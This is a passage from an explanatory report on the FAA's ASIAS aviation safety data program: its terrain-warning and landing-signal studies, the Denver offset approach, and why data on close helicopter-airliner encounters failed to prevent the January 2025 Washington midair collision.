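CAST then did its own study in 2009 and adopted three safety enhancements. One was a review of controllers' minimum altitudes, described in CAST's *Minimum Vectoring Altitude (MVA) Reevaluation* (2018). Another, described in CAST's *TAWS and RNAV Visual or Other Procedures* (2018), introduced approach procedures that kept airplanes farther from the terrain.

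Warnings later decreased at every monitored airport, according to SKYbrary's *TAWS and RNAV Visual or Other Procedures* (2022). SKYbrary's summary gives no figures, and newer warning software could explain part of the decrease.

### Interference with landing signals

In the summer of 2018, a crew let the autopilot land their airplane in good weather without telling air traffic control. A departing aircraft apparently disturbed the radio beam that marks the center of the runway, and the airplane drifted left. The crew noticed at 50 to 70 feet and started a go-around, but the airplane touched down in the grass. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control (ATC) Notification and Pilot Awareness*, a safety alert from July 2021, describes this as one of several such incidents.

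Controllers keep vehicles and taxiing aircraft away from the ILS antennas when the cloud base is below 800 feet or visibility is below two miles. They do not have to do this in better weather, but crews still use automatic landings then for practice or to reduce fatigue. The alert encouraged airlines to have crews tell controllers when they planned an automatic landing, so that controllers could warn them if the area was unprotected.

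The alert does not mention ASIAS, but the program's history links it to an ASIAS study completed in 2021 that was "only possible with fused data". The history does not list the data, but fusion would help because a flight recording can show that an airplane drifted, radar can show that another aircraft was near the antenna, and weather records can show whether controllers had to protect the area.

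Routine flight recordings could also reveal faults in the ILS equipment itself. Inspectors check the equipment every six months, and the Chinese paper *Research on Operational Quality Analysis of Instrument Landing System* (2021) proposes using flight data to monitor it between inspections. No published figures show whether interference incidents became less common after the FAA's alert.

### The offset approach at Denver

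Denver has one of the country's highest rates of TCAS resolution advisories, the cockpit instructions to climb or descend. MITRE attributes this largely to the airport's high elevation and to approaches on two closely spaced parallel runways, 16L and 16R. At the same indicated airspeed, an airplane moves faster through thin air, so pilots have less time to react when two airplanes converge.

MITRE presented its analyses of ASIAS data to a panel assessing the collision risk. The FAA then issued an alert to pilots about the high number of TCAS alerts on these approaches. In 2022 it adopted a new satellite-based approach to runway 16R, angled 3° away from the usual straight path. An airplane on the new approach is about 1,600 feet to the side of the usual path when it is five nautical miles from the point where the two paths meet.

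ASIAS describes the new approach as the culmination of a decade of work on the problem. Neither its history nor MITRE's annual report compares the rate of advisories before and after the change, so it is unclear how much the new approach helped.

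## Has ASIAS made flying safer, and why was the danger at Washington missed?

ASIAS has probably helped reduce some hazards, such as misleading terrain warnings, but there is no reliable estimate of how many accidents it has prevented. The program had access to years of evidence that helicopters and airliners were passing close together at Washington, but its analysts were not monitoring the most useful parts of that evidence. The FAA's air traffic managers had even more evidence, including proposals from their own controllers to move the helicopter route, but they left it where it was.

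### The accident rate

CAST reported that the fatal accident rate for US airlines had fallen 83% by 2007, slightly more than its original goal of 80%. ASIAS could not have contributed, because it began that October and finished its first study the following year.

CAST's next goal was to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025. It does not appear to have published a final result, and whether it met the goal depends heavily on 2025. After a Colgan Air crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009, US passenger airlines went almost 16 years without an accident that killed more than one person. Then the Washington collision killed 67 people in January 2025.

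When accidents are this rare, counting them reveals little about the underlying risk. Suppose that at the 2010 level of risk, airlines would average three major crashes in 15 years, and that halving the risk would cut the average to 1.5. If crashes happen independently, the chance of seeing no more than one would be 20% if nothing had improved and 56% if the risk had halved. A single crash in 15 years therefore fits better with an improvement but is far from proving one.

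ASIAS's contribution is even harder to work out. In the same period, Congress and the FAA raised the experience required of new airline pilots, airlines adopted formal safety management systems, and manufacturers improved cockpit warnings. There is also no comparison group, because ASIAS members fly over 99% of US airline operations. Any benefit also belongs partly to CAST, the FAA and the airlines, which have to act on what ASIAS finds.

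### Audits and reviews

The Department of Transportation's inspector general audited ASIAS in 2013 and 2021. The 2013 audit found progress, but also found that the program's more advanced analysis and inspectors' access to it were still limited. In 2021 the inspector general again found progress but said the FAA still had work to do in predicting risks, deciding which to study first and telling people about them. Both audits assessed how well the FAA was building and using the program, not how many accidents it had prevented.

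The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation*, the third report in a series requested by Congress, recommends that safety data also cover what pilots, controllers and other workers do to keep flights safe, so that analysts can spot trouble before the usual indicators get worse. Most ASIAS metrics count warnings, deviations and other signs of trouble. Washington was an example of what such counts can miss. The tower's operations manager told the NTSB that controllers routinely coped with tightly spaced arrivals by "making it work", and they managed to do so for years.

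### The collision

On the night of January 29, 2025, the PSA jet was circling to land on runway 33 while the Army helicopter flew south along the Potomac on a charted path called Route 4. Even at the route's 200-foot limit, a helicopter over the eastern shore would have passed only about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal descent to runway 33. The gap was smaller farther from the shore, and the route had no defined width.

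The FAA had not designed its helicopter routes to keep helicopters and airplanes apart. But three pilots from the Army battalion told the NTSB they had assumed that staying at or below the published altitude would keep them clear of airplanes. Only one of four Washington-based PSA pilots investigators interviewed knew the routes and their altitudes.

The tower was relying on visual separation. The helicopter crew had reported the airplane in sight and taken responsibility for avoiding it. The jet's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but PSA trained its pilots not to maneuver on a traffic advisory alone. The jet was too low to get a resolution advisory.

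### What the data contained

ASIAS gave investigators early estimates of how often aircraft had come close together near the airport. Price (2026) reported in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the board, that later estimates conflicted with the early ones. The NTSB formed a group to establish what data existed, who could see it and how they had used it.

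The table gives the main figures for airplanes and helicopters near the airport. The last two rows come from the FAA's Performance Data Analysis and Reporting System (PDARS), which reconstructs flight paths from radar. The FAA used PDARS mainly to study efficiency.

| Data | Period | Events | Total | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' ASAP reports | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | Close calls | 85 | 1.5 |
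| Controllers' ATSAP reports | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | Close calls | 26 | 0.2 |
| Mandatory occurrence reports | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | Close calls | 90 | 0.7 |
| Airline recordings | 2021–2024 | Traffic advisories | 5,328 | 111 |
| Airline recordings | 2021–2024 | Resolution advisories | 78 | 1.6 |
| ASIAS radar analysis | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | Under 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | 390 |
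| ASIAS radar analysis | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | Under 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically | 85 | 2.2 |
| PDARS, Routes 1 and 4 | Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | Within 1,000 feet | 4,067 | 65.6 |
| PDARS, Routes 1 and 4 | Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | Within 500 feet | 348 | 5.6 |

ASIAS analysts made their radar count after the accident. The 15,214 encounters amounted to 1.6% of the airport's 944,179 commercial operations in the period, or about 13 a day. The 85 closest, which are not the same events as the 85 pilot reports, happened about once every two weeks. The NTSB's report puts them at 0.004% of operations, but 85 divided by 944,179 is 0.009%.

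The PDARS figures are also inconsistent about the number of months they cover. January 2018 to February 2025 is 86 months, but the monthly averages are correct only if the analysts had about 62 months of data. They may have left out two years, perhaps because of the pandemic, but the NTSB does not explain the difference.

Many of these 15,214 encounters may have involved legal visual separation, which radar cannot distinguish from a near miss, so it would be wrong to call them all near misses.

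But the figures did show how often safety near the airport might depend on one pilot seeing another aircraft, and the NTSB thought they could have revealed this before the accident. Visual separation is least reliable at night, when an airplane's lights can blend into the city's, and about two-thirds of the advisories in the airline recordings occurred at night.

PDARS also showed that helicopters often flew too high. Between January 2024 and January 2025, 260 of the 523 flights through the northern part of Route 4 exceeded the altitude limit at least once. This mattered a great deal because the planned gap was 75 feet or less.

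### Why the pattern stayed hidden

ASIAS had identified some risk around the Georgetown and Memorial bridges, north of the airport, and around the Wilson Bridge to the south. The evidence came from resolution advisories, which arriving airplanes no longer get once they are close to the runway.

Traffic advisories could have filled the gap, but most flights nationwide do not record them, and at Washington about half of commercial aircraft did not. The missing data made the problem look smaller, but the recordings ASIAS received still contained more than 5,000 traffic advisories caused by helicopters over four years, or 68 for every resolution advisory.

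Comparisons with other airports were misleading too. Between February 2020 and February 2025, Washington had 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7. It ranked 114th of the 257 airports compared. At Denver, a high rate had helped draw attention to a problem with two parallel approaches. Washington's below-average rate did not draw attention to a single dangerous crossing near the ground, because it combined encounters of every kind.

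It was also hard to tell which helicopters were involved. Ground receivers picked up 366 resolution advisories within 10 nautical miles of the airport between April 2023 and March 2025. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123 cases. Of these, 56 were helicopters, nearly all belonging to police or medical operators. In the PDARS sample, however, military flights made up 79% of helicopter traffic on the area's routes. Army helicopters may have been underrepresented partly because aircraft that do not broadcast ADS-B are harder to identify afterward.

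ASIAS could have looked directly at the distances between aircraft. It had access to ARIA's data on close encounters and to the advisories picked up by ground receivers, but did not actively monitor either. Participants can ask the program to analyze a group of similar events, which works well when someone already suspects a problem.

PSA did not ask, because it had not identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters at the airport. It required pilots to report resolution advisories but not traffic advisories, and it had no access to the distances in ARIA or PDARS. Its ASIAS dashboards were three to six months behind. This delay could hide a new problem for a while, but it cannot explain why the airline missed one that had gone on for years. The pilots' and controllers' unions said they had not found the risk in their reviews of safety data either.

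The Army did not participate in ASIAS and rarely used outside safety data. Defense Department policy required it to monitor flight data, but an Army official testified that nobody had funded the program. The Army's own near-miss system contained 24 reports from October 2019 to February 2025, none from near the airport. The brigade's safety manager said its pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident.

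Civilian helicopter operators were mostly unaware that they were setting off alerts in airliners, because a helicopter without TCAS gets no alert. When one operator learned about this, it changed its procedures. An Army representative told the NTSB that the same information would have been valuable to the Army. The controllers' union had agreements with 35 airlines to match pilots' reports with controllers' reports, but it had no such agreement with any military operator.

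Even if ASIAS had counted the encounters earlier, someone would have had to decide whether 390 a month, or 13 a day, was too many. There was no standard definition of a close encounter, so there was no good way to compare Washington with other airports. Still, the count would have been harder to dismiss than complaints from a few controllers.

### Who was responsible

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first cited the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failing to regularly review the routes and the available data, and failing to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision.

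Most of this criticism falls on the Air Traffic Organization, the part of the FAA that runs air traffic control. In 2013 an airplane and a military helicopter nearly collided in the same area. Controllers at the tower formed a working group, which proposed moving or eliminating the part of Route 4 next to the airport. The group raised the idea again in later years, but members recalled hearing little from senior managers about why nothing happened.

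The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including one where the aircraft later collided. The FAA refused because its charting rules reserved the term for places where aircraft might conflict on the ground. FAA rules also required annual reviews of the chart, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had done them.

The Air Traffic Organization also had ARIA, software that flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, which includes about four months after the accident. The NTSB does not limit this total to encounters with helicopters. FAA reviewers classed none of the 874 as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported close calls during the same period. The reviewers looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule and did not normally check for voluntary reports of the same event. A regional safety manager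 acknowledged that two reviewers might judge the chance of a collision differently.

In 2022 the FAA introduced another process for examining groups of encounters and the safeguards that should have prevented them. The FAA stopped using it after three months to revise it, and had still not introduced it nationwide when the NTSB finished its report. The NTSB also described a poor safety culture, in which some staff feared retaliation for raising concerns.

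ASIAS has a smaller share of the responsibility. Its analysts could probably have made a similar count before the accident using data already available to the program. But they had no power to move a route, and the people with that power had already heard from the controllers. The NTSB addressed none of its 50 recommendations to MITRE or the ASIAS governing body.

The NTSB also criticized the Army, calling its failure to monitor helicopter flight data an "unacceptable oversight". An Army report released in October 2026 found systemic failures, according to *New Army report reveals systemic failures leading to deadly DCA mid-air collision* (Bash, 2026).

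The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, largely accepted the criticism of his agency. According to AIN's *FAA Progresses on NTSB Recs in Midair Investigation, but Much To Do* (2026), he told senators that the problem was not a lack of data but "a failure to translate that data into action". His explanation fits the Air Traffic Organization better than PSA or the Army, which could not see much of the relevant data.

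A separate review reached a similar conclusion in November 2026. The National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed* reported that the FAA had not consistently used its safety information to spot new hazards or check whether its fixes had worked. The review committee thought the agency too often corrected breaches of procedure without asking why the hazard existed. The committee also found that the Army's preflight risk assessment for the helicopter had not explicitly listed collision with a civilian aircraft as a hazard.

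### What has changed since

The FAA restricted helicopters near the airport within days of the accident, according to the FAA's *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair*, and in March 2025 it removed the part of Route 4 next to the airport from its charts. A year later it suspended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes in most controlled airspace around busy airports. Controllers there must now use radar to keep them a set distance apart. Bedford said the decision came from a data analysis that showed how heavily the system relied on pilots seeing each other.

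Two of the recommendations that the NTSB (2026) sent to the FAA in February directly address the gaps in the data. In Recommendation A-26-37, the NTSB asks the FAA to create an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database showing where encounters happen. The FAA could build much of the database from its own radar data without exposing any airline's flight recordings or pilots' reports. In Recommendation A-26-38, the NTSB asks the FAA to promptly notify everyone involved in a near midair collision or resolution advisory, while the relevant data still exist.

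The FAA's replies, published in May 2026, gave few details. It said it was creating new ways to share data on near midair collisions, according to The Air Current, and promised an update on all the recommendations by May 31, 2027. The Army agreed, at least in principle, with seven of its eight recommendations, including the proposal to start monitoring helicopter flight data. The exception was about how it should organize its safety staff.

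In July, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy complained that many of the serious safety gaps were no closer to a solution (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). By September the board had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). AVweb's *NTSB* (Ryan, 2026) names only one of the recommendations in dispute, which would require aircraft to carry equipment that receives and displays ADS-B signals. It is unclear whether the recommendations on the database and prompt notification are among the other ten. There is little sign that either system was operating by late 2026.

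The inspector general planned to begin an audit by September 2026 of how the Air Traffic Organization manages safety and shares data. Some older problems have continued. According to AIN's *Task Group* (2026), the National Academies committee found that controllers at the airport assigned no altitudes to helicopters during four days of operations in November, even though pilots are told on the helicopter chart to expect assigned altitudes. The FAA had also put the word "should" before each altitude on that chart, which in FAA usage makes the altitude optional, while the altitudes were still binding under the Army's 2007 agreement with the FAA. In its second report, the committee will examine records of close calls involving military aircraft.
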